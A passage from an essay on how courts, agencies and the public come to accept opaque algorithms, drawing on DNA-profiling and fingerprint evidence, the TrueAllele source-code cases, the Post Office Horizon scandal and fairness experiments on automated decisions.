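Closure can also be temporary. Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, repeat Latour's example of the New Orleans flood defences, whose shape was a routine matter for engineers until Hurricane Katrina made it a national political question. They think that people have never properly taken sides over algorithms in this way, and that public worry instead led straight to ethics guidelines and draft laws. They blame the standard definition of an algorithm as a computerised method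 for solving problems, which gives opponents little to disagree about. The SyRI case is at least partial evidence against their view, since campaigners took sides against the Dutch state and won without ever seeing the risk model.

Closure is also hard to reach because it takes time. The definition of unemployment changes so rarely that several generations of critics can examine the same one. If an agency retrains its neural network every year, or rents a language model that the supplier keeps replacing, people have to assess a new model before they have finished assessing the old one.

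### Systems and the people who represent them

Niklas Luhmann, a German sociologist, argued in *Trust* (1968) that modern life would be impossible if people had to understand everything they depend on. They trust whole systems, such as money, because they expect everyone else to do so and assume that specialists are keeping watch. Anthony Giddens added in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) that this impersonal trust needs support from "access points", where people meet the system's representatives. For example, airline passengers who cannot inspect the engines can still see whether the cabin crew are calm.

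The American banking crisis of 1933 illustrates both ideas. Frightened depositors withdrew so much cash that President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. On 12 March he explained on the radio how banks worked and how they would reopen. Within about two weeks, people had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded. Few of them could have judged a bank's accounts, but they had heard Roosevelt take responsibility, and a law passed three days before the broadcast allowed the Federal Reserve to supply the reopened banks with currency.

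A black-box model could meet Luhmann's condition. An agency could have outside specialists test the model regularly, and claimants would not need to follow the tests any more than depositors follow a bank audit. Giddens's condition is harder to meet, because even a friendly and competent caseworker knows no more than the claimant about why she scored 0.83. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a judge may question a lawyer or a witness but is highly unlikely to question a computer, and would hardly know how to begin.

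The banking case also differs from welfare in that depositors could have kept their money at home, so bringing it back showed trust. People who need benefits have to put up with whatever system the agency uses, so continuing to apply does not show that they trust it.

### National habits of testing knowledge

An approach that convinces people in one country may not convince people in another. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that each country had its own "civic epistemology", or accepted ways of testing claims before acting on them. Americans tended to set rival experts against each other in public, often in court, and to demand numerical evidence. The British relied more on experienced people with a reputation for serving the public. Germans looked to committees that represented the main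 institutions and viewpoints.

The British habit failed badly over BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers assured the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. In a review in Issues in Science and Technology, Ravetz blames official complacency, including the failure to keep a database of affected cattle and herds. He connects this complacency with the closed, informal style of regulation that the Victorian actuaries had defended.

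Jasanoff's account suggests that Americans might accept a deep network after hostile experts had tried to discredit it in court, while Germans might accept one after a broadly representative committee had approved it. The British might want a respected figure to vouch for it, but someone who could not explain its results would find that difficult. These are guesses based on broad descriptions of each country, and national habits change. After the BSE crisis, for example, Britain set up a Food Standards Agency whose board meets in public.

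### A network beside an official statistic

Some conditions for acceptance carry over from conventional statistics to learned models much better than others.

| Condition | Unemployment rate | Welfare agency's network |
|---|---|---|
| Same treatment for everyone | One definition for all respondents | One set of weights for all claims |
| No room for personal favour | Yes, once officials fix the definition | Yes, in the calculation of the score |
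| Published error rate | Margin of sampling error | Possible, if the agency also checks unflagged claims |
| Someone chose the categories | Yes | Only the inputs and the outcome |
| Someone can state the rule | Yes | No |
| Someone can say what a result means | The statistics office | Developers can explain the design but not why one claim scored high |

The error rate is harder to measure than the table suggests, because an agency that investigates only flagged claims cannot tell how many problems the network missed. Suppose the network flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims and investigators find problems in 320 of them. The agency then knows that 680 flags were wrong. If it also checks 500 randomly chosen unflagged claims and finds problems in 50, it can estimate that about 900 of the 9,000 unflagged claims have one. That would mean the network caught roughly a quarter of the problems.

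The right-hand column could also describe many older systems. Official statisticians weight their samples and adjust for the seasons, and few citizens could explain either step. Ordinary software can also become too complex for its makers to understand. *Algorithmic Regimes* (2024), by Jarke, Prietl and colleagues, quotes the programmer Ellen Ullman, who wrote that the longer a system runs, the less any one person understands it. It is therefore fair to question whether official calculations used to be transparent. But programmers can still find the line of code that produced a disputed result, and a statistician can recalculate the rate without the seasonal adjustment. As Jarke and colleagues point out, machine learning infers its rules from data, so no programmer wrote the line of code that a critic would want to check.

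Earlier machines did not have this effect. Herman Hollerith's tabulator counted punched cards for the 1890 US census and replaced much human labour. But it used the categories officials had printed on the census form, and a clerk could have recounted the cards by hand, given enough time.

### Where machine learning gets its authority

Recent studies have looked at the people who build these models. Moss (2021), in *The Objective Function*, spent nearly two years among machine-learning researchers, mainly at a laboratory in New York and on training courses. At one meeting, a senior researcher told colleagues that "your objective function is subjective". The objective function is the quantity that training tries to make as small or as large as possible. For the welfare network, it could be

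L = −(1/n) Σ [w·y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

where p is the score of a past claim, y is 1 if an investigator marked the claim as incorrect and 0 if not, and w says how much worse it is to miss an incorrect claim than to suspect a correct one. Someone has to choose w. If w is 1, a claim with a 30 percent chance of being incorrect should score about 0.30. If w is 5, the same claim should score about 0.68.

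The network therefore has an author who can answer for something important. A legislature could debate whether w should be 1 or 5 without understanding any of the network's weights. But Moss argues that in practice researchers use the objective function both to do their work and to present the result as objective. The output of such a system is best only by the measure that somebody chose, but Jarke and colleagues make the related criticism that it looks like the best solution, so every alternative seems worse by definition.

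Moss also concludes that machine learning takes much of its authority from the courts, hospitals and banks that adopt it. This reverses Porter's account, in which weak officials borrow authority from numbers. Both can be true of one agency, which may cite the model as proof of its impartiality while the public takes the model seriously because a government office uses it. In that case, neither the agency nor the model gives the public an independent reason to believe the score. This is a plausible extension of Moss's argument, not a finding about welfare offices, because Moss studied developers.

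Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, argue that people can judge a model politically without seeing inside it. They call the opposite view a category mistake, like touring the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asking where the university is. It confuses knowing how a system works with knowing what is at stake in using it. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, have learned to exploit surge pricing without seeing the algorithm.

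But those drivers see new prices all day and can compare them with each other. A welfare claimant may receive one decision a year and never learn that a model was involved. Longo and Kudina are right that people can campaign against fraud scoring before anyone understands how the network works, but a claimant who wants her payments restored usually needs to know why the agency stopped them.

### Accepted numbers can be wrong

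People can come to trust a worthless tool in the same ways these accounts describe. Ravetz warns that people may put faith in numbers "just because they are numbers". His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He believes the calculations behind it had no foundation in reality.

Mennicken and Espeland connect the 2008 financial crisis with Gaussian copulas, a family of formulas that banks used to estimate how likely many loans were to fail together. If two loans each have a 5 percent chance of default and are independent, the probability that both will default is 0.25 percent. If the formula's correlation setting is 0.5, the probability is about 1.2 percent, nearly five times as high. Specialists could understand the formula, but some settings made joint failure look rarer than it was, and buyers treated the results as facts.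 Mennicken and Espeland describe a wider crisis of faith in numbers that the crash intensified.

A published error rate offers no guarantee either. *Beyond transparency: computational reliabilism* (2025), part of a literature on when people may rely on an algorithm without seeing how it works, opens with an example. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminal" faces from "non-criminal" ones. It scored 0.954 on a common measure, the probability that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. But the category was indefensible, because "criminal" meant that the police wanted the person or a court had convicted him. The two sets of photographs also came from different places, so the network may have learned to recognise the source.

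The sociology can still help to separate deserved trust from undeserved trust, because some sources of trust would disappear if the tool were bad and others would not. A score with two decimal places on official paper would look just as convincing if the network were useless. By contrast, Pasteur's demonstration would have humiliated him if the vaccine had failed. Publishing the Corps's interest rate let rivals attack it, and Ravetz observes that environmental risk assessment became stronger by admitting its uncertainties. A welfare agency that randomly checks unflagged claims risks similar embarrassment if its model is bad.

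## How did courts come to accept DNA profiling and other technical evidence?

Criminal courts document how they came to trust a technique more fully than most institutions do, because the defence has a strong motive to challenge it and a judge has to rule on the challenge. Cole (2017), in *Establishing Culpability*, describes how nineteenth-century American judges welcomed photographs as evidence free of the bias and bad memory of human witnesses. Many of these judges still allowed photographs only to illustrate a witness's testimony. Surveillance film had no such witness, and from the late 1960s courts began to accept it on its own.

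### Two tests for new methods

American judges usually apply one of two tests to decide whether a jury may hear a new kind of expert evidence. The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man accused of murder offered the results of a blood-pressure test, a forerunner of the lie detector, to show he was telling the truth. The court excluded the results, ruling that a technique must first gain "general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess reliability for themselves. They consider whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it.

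The outcome under *Frye* depends heavily on which field is consulted, since people who earn their living from a technique generally accept it. *Daubert* requires evidence, but the judge who weighs it may have no scientific training. Neither test fully explains what courts do. Some historians whom Cole cites think judges kept out the lie detector because it threatened to replace the jury, rather than because it worked badly. Another scholar suspects that judges cared more about who was asking to use it, since nearly all the requests came from defendants.

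### DNA profiling from 1984 to 1996

The geneticist Alec Jeffreys invented DNA profiling at the University of Leicester in 1984. In its first murder investigation, it cleared a young man who had confessed, and it later helped convict Colin Pitchfork. Commercial laboratories introduced the technique in American courts in 1987, and defence lawyers hardly challenged it for about two years. Its promoters called it "DNA fingerprinting", which associated it with a method jurors already trusted.

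The first serious challenge to DNA profiling came in New York in 1989. Joseph Castro was accused of killing a neighbour and her young daughter, and a company called Lifecodes reported that blood on his watch matched the mother's. The biologist Eric Lander, a defence witness, showed that Lifecodes had not followed its own rule for deciding when two samples match. Experts from both sides then met without the lawyers and agreed that the results were not reliable enough to use. The judge accepted the science behind DNA profiling but excluded the match because the laboratory had carried out the test badly. Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was the victim's, so Lifecodes had apparently reached the right answer without adequate grounds.

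The next dispute was over how rare a matching profile is. A person inherits two variants, called alleles, at each place on the chromosomes that a laboratory examines. If the variants have frequencies p and q in the population, about 2pq of people have both. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, that is one person in 100. A match at four such places gives

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million

The multiplication is valid only if the variants occur independently. In 1991 the geneticists Richard Lewontin and Daniel Hartl objected that people often marry within their own communities, so a profile that is rare nationally may be much more common in one community. If every variant in the example were twice as common in the suspect's community, the figure there would be about one in 390,000.

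In 1992 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, proposed using deliberately high frequencies. Using a frequency of at least 0.1 for every variant in the example changes the answer to one in 6.25 million. Some courts took the committee's caution as a sign that geneticists had not accepted the method. *A Tale of Two Sciences*, Murphy's (2012) review of David Kaye's history of DNA evidence, reports that Kaye, a legal scholar, thought these courts were wrong and observed that judges had largely stopped worrying about the committee's concerns before scientists formally answered them. In 1994 Lander and his former opponent Bruce Budowle, an FBI scientist, announced in *Nature* that the dispute was over. A second committee agreed in 1996 that experts could multiply the frequencies, with a small correction for shared ancestry.

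The dispute over DNA profiling ended partly because laboratories replaced the procedure that critics had attacked. They moved to a newer technique that counts short repeated DNA sequences, and these counts are easier to compare than the blurred bands in the Castro case. A working group led by the FBI had also issued guidelines in 1989, and a 1994 statute provided for national quality standards.

### Paperwork that jurors can follow

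In *Truth Machine* (2008), Michael Lynch, Simon Cole, Ruth McNally and Kathleen Jordan argue that much of the authority of a DNA result comes from administration, which they call "administrative objectivity". An officer seals a swab in a numbered bag, everyone who handles the bag signs for it, and the laboratory follows a written protocol and records what happened to its control samples. These records let jurors trace the swab from the crime scene to the laboratory, even though they cannot check the chemistry.

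Critics can use the same records to look for mistakes. At O. J. Simpson's murder trial in 1995, his lawyers hardly disputed the theory of DNA profiling. They concentrated on how the police had collected and stored the blood, and emphasized that a detective had carried a vial of Simpson's blood around for hours before handing it in. On this account, the protocols did more than make the evidence look reliable, because the prosecution could lose its case over a breach.

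Some arguments continued after the courts accepted DNA profiling. Murphy compares Kaye's history with a much more sceptical book by Sheldon Krimsky and Tania Simoncelli and finds that both call for more openness and accountability in forensic work.

### Fingerprints, which courts accepted first and measured later

Fingerprinting had no comparable period of dispute. Its early supporters described it as a mechanical process in which the finger records itself. Cole shows that this reputation gradually spread from taking prints to interpreting them, although interpretation depends on an examiner's judgement. In 1919 a practitioner claimed that all experts comparing the same two prints must reach the same verdict. Theodore Porter called this kind of authority mechanical objectivity, but the examiners had no fixed rule to follow and did not agree, for instance, on how many matching details were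 enough.

Large studies of how often fingerprint examiners are wrong appeared only around 2011, a century after courts began convicting people on their testimony. In 2016, President Obama's council of scientific advisers concluded that the rate of false matches could be as high as one in 306 based on one study, or one in 18 based on another. The council still judged the method valid, but thought jurors would expect far fewer mistakes. Lynch and his colleagues describe an "inversion of credibility", in which DNA profiling first benefited from the prestige of fingerprinting, then survived its own disputes and became the standard critics used to judge fingerprinting inadequate.

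New Jersey is now re-examining fingerprint identification. French Lee was convicted of two restaurant burglaries, and only fingerprints linked him to the crimes. An algorithm searching a national database had picked him out, and an examiner had confirmed the match. State of New Jersey (2026) argued that a hearing on reliability would be a costly way to establish what everyone already knew. Writing for a unanimous court in *State v. French G. Lee*, Chief Justice Rabner (2026) replied that a century of use did not relieve the trial judge of the duty to assess the evidence. Under an order from the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2026), a retired judge is due to lead the hearing between September 2026 and March 2027.

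### Should the defence see the source code?

Several people may leave DNA on the same gun. Their variants overlap, some do not show up, and stray ones appear. Laboratories increasingly give such mixtures to software that works out how well different combinations of people would explain the measurements. Its result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(measurements if the suspect contributed) / P(measurements if an unrelated person did instead)

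A ratio of 1,000 means that the measurements are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if he did not. This differs from odds of 1,000 to one that he contributed, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence left him as one of a million equally likely people, a ratio of 1,000 would make the odds about 1,000 to one against.

The best-known dispute over such software is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*, which the New Jersey Appellate Division decided in 2021. In 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's escape route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked him to the mask, and TrueAllele, a program sold by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, linked him to the revolver too.

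Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code to check whether it correctly carried out the method Cybergenetics had published. They pointed to FST, a program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. An expert who examined FST's code found that under certain conditions the program dropped part of the DNA data from the calculation without telling the user, which could overstate the evidence against a defendant. The city's validation studies had not revealed this.

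Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read TrueAllele's code under supervision. The expert would have to take notes by hand and accept automatic liability of $1 million for any breach. The code has about 170,000 lines, and its developer, Mark Perlin, estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to finish. Perlin considered the code irrelevant to the case, but the judges took his estimate as proof that the company's offer was inadequate.

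The court required the prosecution to hand over the code and records of its design, testing, faults and changes, under an order protecting the company's secrets. It did not rule on whether TrueAllele was reliable. A later defendant must also show a particular need, and the judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company, and anything unusual about the case.

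Eighteen other courts had refused similar requests, but the New Jersey Appellate Division gave their rulings little weight. Many of those rulings relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, which relied on two studies that Perlin co-wrote. This closely fits Bruno Latour's account of how claims come to be accepted as fact, because each new ruling made the first one harder to question without adding evidence.

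### Testing a program or reading it

Perlin answered that validation studies show whether a program works and that the defence was free to try TrueAllele for itself. Schwartz, writing for New Jersey's attorney general in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*, argued that testing had found all the errors the court relied on, and that independent code review had never found an error in this type of software. STRmix (2021), the maker of a rival program, also published a rebuttal of the court's remarks about errors in its software. By its own count, it had found 14 errors, three because case results looked odd and eleven because someone calculated intermediate results a second way.

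The court had conceded that testing first exposed the STRmix errors, so the critics have the stronger argument about that program. The case for reading code is stronger with FST. Its hidden rule applied only when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, so a test would have missed it unless the sample met that condition and someone knew the correct answer. Testing and code review therefore catch different faults. A later New Jersey case also suggests that courts can demand scrutiny without rejecting the technology. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) held a hearing on STRmix and then refused to exclude its results.

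In March 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Perlin in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026). TrueAllele had produced a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion linking Anderson to a gun. The court held that evidence can be "reliable enough" for a jury without being perfect, and that the defence did not need the program's code. It relied on a study with a false-positive rate of one in 20,000, and on five other programs that had given similar ratios for the same samples. Perlin had helped to write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies, but the judges thought this was a matter for cross-examination.

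The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because *Pickett* was about what a defendant may see while preparing for a hearing on reliability, and *Anderson* was about whether the evidence was reliable enough to admit. Anderson's lawyers also had more material, including the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a working copy of TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it on. Cybergenetics complains in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* (2024) that the lawyers refused to run any tests. One defense expert had read some of the code for an earlier case but did not link any specific fault to TrueAllele at the hearing.

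Courts disagree about whose acceptance counts. New Jersey's judges wanted to know what computer scientists thought of the program, whereas Bove held that the relevant experts were specialists in forensic DNA. Forensic scientists may approve a method without examining the software that carries it out, so the New Jersey view is safer when a program is new.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

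British courts trusted a much more ordinary program, the Post Office's accounting system Horizon, with far worse results. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices of offences such as theft and false accounting. The Post Office itself brought most of the prosecutions, and the main evidence was usually a shortfall shown by Horizon, which Fujitsu maintained.

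Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and expected most computer errors to be obvious or the result of bad data entry. Courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence that it does not. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence about Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors that defendants did not see, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In one case, a worker moving £8,000 to another branch pressed a key again when the screen did not respond, and a fault caused Horizon to record four transfers and show a false shortfall of £24,000.

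In 2019 a High Court judge found that such faults could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions by statute. In January 2025 the government began asking for views on changing the presumption.

Programmers had written Horizon's rules, and engineers could trace its faults, so it was not a black-box model. The injustice came from requiring people to prove an error when only their accusers had the records. A similar presumption would help an agency even more if it used a deep network, but would establish even less. A network works correctly, in the ordinary sense, whenever the computer multiplies the inputs by the right weights, even if the result is a score of 0.83 for an honest claimant.

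### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, *Daubert*'s requirements, now in Federal Rule of Evidence 702, apply to expert witnesses. But a police officer who runs a face-recognition program and reports the result may know nothing about how the program works, and it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the program is reliable.

The committee that drafts the rules tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. The version it published in August 2025, reproduced in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of simple scientific instruments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some said the rule was premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that such evidence was already reaching criminal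 courts.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule for now, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). It rewrote the draft, which now covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants, reports in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years.

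The notes to the draft list a lack of interpretability as one reason for concern, but the draft would not exclude a black-box model for that reason alone. It would also do little for a welfare claimant, because American agencies generally do not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence in their own hearings.

### What a deep network has in common with DNA profiling

An agency could copy most of the administrative side of DNA profiling without anyone having to understand the network's 2.3 million weights. It could record which version of the network scored a claim, who entered the data and what an official did with the result. It could keep a log of errors and show it to claimants, which the Post Office did not do. It could also let outside experts run the network on cases they choose, as Anderson's lawyers could have done with TrueAllele.

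When researchers finally measured the errors of fingerprint examiners, they gave the examiners pairs of prints from known sources and counted the wrong answers, ignoring how the examiners had reached them. The same method works for a network that compares faces or fingerprints. It is harder to use on the welfare network, because nobody can produce a thousand realistic claims and know for certain which are honest, as a laboratory can mix DNA from people it has already identified.

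Good results in one place may not carry over to another. The US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers describes a 2025 case, *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, in which a judge excluded DNA evidence partly because of gaps in the laboratory's capabilities. The sample was unusually difficult because six relatives had used the same comforter. Similarly, an agency that buys a network tested in another city can't be sure it will work as well on its own claimants until it has tested it on them.

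DNA profiling depends most heavily on scientific theory when its likelihood ratios are too large to test. If a program's ratios are correct, at most one in k people who did not contribute to the sample should get a ratio of k or more. An expert with 27,000 profiles can check this for a ratio of 1,000, which no more than about 27 non-contributors should reach on average. Nobody can check a ratio of 11.5 trillion this way, so the only reason to believe it is that the laws of inheritance and measured frequencies justify multiplying many small probabilities together.

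No such laws connect a claimant's 300 entries with fraud. This matters less if the network's scores are meant only as probabilities, because an agency can check them by counting. About 83 of every 100 claims that score 0.83 should turn out to be incorrect. But if the economy, the benefit rules or the mix of applicants changes, the agency has no theory to rely on and has to count again.

Theory also allowed Lewontin and Hartl to identify which assumption in DNA profiling they doubted, and a committee to correct for it. STRmix's developers could calculate a result a second way because they knew what the program was supposed to do. New Jersey's question of whether the code correctly carries out the method can be asked about the software that loads a deep network's data and trains it, but not about the network's weights, because there is no separate method to compare them with.

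## Do people accept decisions that nobody can explain to them?

In experiments, people usually rate a decision as less fair when a machine makes it than when a person does. Explanations raise the ratings, but so do a brief check by an official and a sentence that mentions the rules, which give the affected person much less. Researchers mostly ask about fairness or trust, which are related to social acceptance (people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide) but not quite the same.

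### A person in charge

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration made by a human alone, by an algorithm alone, or by a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human alone. Human review of the algorithm's recommendation eliminated that gap, even when the human barely looked at the case. It closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

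In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), participants similarly rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but they rated decisions by a human and an AI together much like those by a human alone.

The welfare agency could therefore reassure many people by having a clerk glance at each flagged claim, although this would catch few mistakes. The test in British law is whether human involvement was meaningful, but the public may not distinguish a meaningful review from a cursory one. However, each participant in the 2026 study saw either a thorough review or a brief one, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice in the Dutch law journal NJB of a seminar on the study. People who saw both might have objected to the brief one.

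### A hearing and a flowchart

An earlier pair of American experiments tested whether a machine judge could make up the difference without human help. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) first gave 1,710 people a story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The story described the decision-maker, whether human or algorithm, as highly competent. In some versions the man was given a hearing, which in the algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words.

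The stories also varied in whether anyone could follow the reasoning. In one version, the decision-maker used a flowchart that let John see how much each factor mattered and work out what would have happened with different facts. In the other, the process was too complex to describe in simple terms. The two versions differ much as the welfare agency's points table differs from its deep network. A second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people and measured fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

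| Change to the bail decision | Average effect on the fairness rating |
|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a judge | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.29 |
| Anyone can follow the reasoning | +0.30 |

Participants rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a judge who offered neither. But hearings and clear reasoning helped human judges about as much as algorithms, so a judge who offered both was still rated fairer than an algorithm that did. An agency whose officials already listen to claimants and explain their decisions therefore could not expect an algorithm to seem as fair as those officials just because it offered the same things.

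These participants marked down incomprehensible reasoning by about the same amount whether it came from a person or a machine. The penalty was modest, at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. These results are relevant to the argument that critics apply a double standard by demanding more transparency from machines than from people.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia then estimated why people preferred the human judge. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 percent of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. The belief that it understood John's perspective less well accounted for 12 percent, and the feeling that he had less of a voice for only 2 percent. If that is right, proof of accuracy might win people over more than a sympathetic manner would. But the estimate assumes that no unmeasured attitude shaped both these beliefs and the preference itself, which the researchers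 could not test. For example, someone who already dislikes machine judges may call them inaccurate for that reason.

### What a decision letter needs to contain

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), Henning and Langenbach compared different kinds of reasons given in official letters. The 4,250 participants in Germany read about a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place and a student who applied for a master's degree. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

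The daycare letter, for example, had five versions, all refusing the mother a place. The first gave no reasons. The second added only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". The third described the general criteria for allocating places. The last two gave the criteria and a reason specific to her. One stated the cause (the centres she had chosen were full), and the other gave a counterfactual (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away).

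The table shows how much each addition raised the fairness rating, again on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reasons.

| Addition to the letter | Official's decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| Criteria and a counterfactual | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Criteria and the cause | +0.82 | +1.22 |

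Individual reasons helped automated decisions most. They reduced the gap between human and automated decisions to about 0.2 points, less than half the gap with the other letters. Henning and Langenbach point out that German administrative law nonetheless allows exceptions to the duty to give reasons when a decision is automated.

The result in the first row is more troubling. That sentence gave applicants no information, since every authority has to follow the applicable regulations, yet it raised the ratings of both kinds of decision. When an official decided university admissions, it raised ratings as much as individual reasons did and more than the general criteria did. The criteria in that letter were unusually long, which may have put readers off, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

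All the reasons in these letters were simple, and participants had no cause to doubt them. An agency that uses a deep network would struggle to give such reasons honestly, but it could have a language model write every claimant a specific and plausible letter, whether or not the reasons in it were true. Participants rated what they read, so they might well have rated a false letter as highly as a true one.

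The Dutch study *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how explaining a decision and giving outsiders access to the algorithm each affect trust. It used two stories, one about a refused visa and one about suspected welfare fraud, where officials have more discretion. Explanation increased trust more than access did, and part of the increase extended to the human decision-maker. The effects were not consistent across the two stories, so the visa result cannot be assumed to hold for welfare fraud.

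*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) confirmed the benefit of explanation but found that access mattered too, according to FORRT, which keeps a database of replications. This qualifies the idea that disclosure does little for public trust. People may value knowing that someone could inspect a model even if they would never do so themselves.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) examines police software that makes recommendations to the public. The second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that included instructions for getting the result a person wanted. An early summary, *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), called the benefit of these instructions "limited but real". The published article concludes that explanations in any form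 strengthen trust, and suggests that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This would also account for the effect of the empty sentence in the German letters. A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that people learned anything useful from an explanation.

### When explanation costs accuracy

In the studies discussed so far, people have not had to give up anything for an explanation. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, examined what happens when they have to give up accuracy. In seven studies with 2,475 people, they first established that people want AI to be explainable. Samples chosen to resemble the American and British populations rated its importance at about 3.7 out of 5 across a range of uses. In a smaller American study, the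 typical rating was 5 for parole decisions and 2 for organising photographs. Participants in that study rated explainability about as important when the AI only made recommendations as when it made the decision, so having a human decide may make a process seem fairer without removing the wish for an explanation.

Participants' preferences changed when they had to choose between accuracy and explainability. On a slider from an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable to one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate", they favoured accuracy on average. They favoured it more when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanation more. But in the largest study, which had 1,344 participants, the differences by stakes and scarcity were extremely small.

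Participants' general preference for accuracy is unsurprising given the slider's extremes, since a model that is never accurate is useless however clear it is. A real agency would more likely face a difference in accuracy of a few percentage points, and with tabular data there may be no difference. Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as avoiding mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. Participants also had to take the accuracy as given, which a real agency cannot do.

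Two citizens' juries in England considered the same choice for much longer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry spent five days questioning experts and debating. The organisers chose them to resemble the English population and paid them £500 each. The jurors considered stroke diagnosis, matching donor kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and a criminal justice case involving the risk of reoffending.

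For each, they voted for one of three systems. The first provided a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as an expert and showed which factors mattered, but not how. The third was a deep learning system that was more accurate than experts but provided no explanation.

| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
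|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' comments suggest some reasons for this pattern. They thought that job applicants could use an explanation to improve their chances and offenders could use one to change their behaviour. They also worried more about bias in the data on hiring and crime, and expected explanations to help people find and challenge it. They felt that kidney patients mainly needed to know they had a match. One juror compared it to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. High stakes cannot explain the pattern, because a stroke and a criminal charge are both serious.

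That comparison leaves out the patients who did not get a kidney. The choice of witnesses may have encouraged the jurors to overlook them. For the medical scenarios, the witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors. For the other two scenarios, the jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from anyone the systems might reject. The organisers also set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, so the votes do not show how much accuracy jurors would give up in practice.

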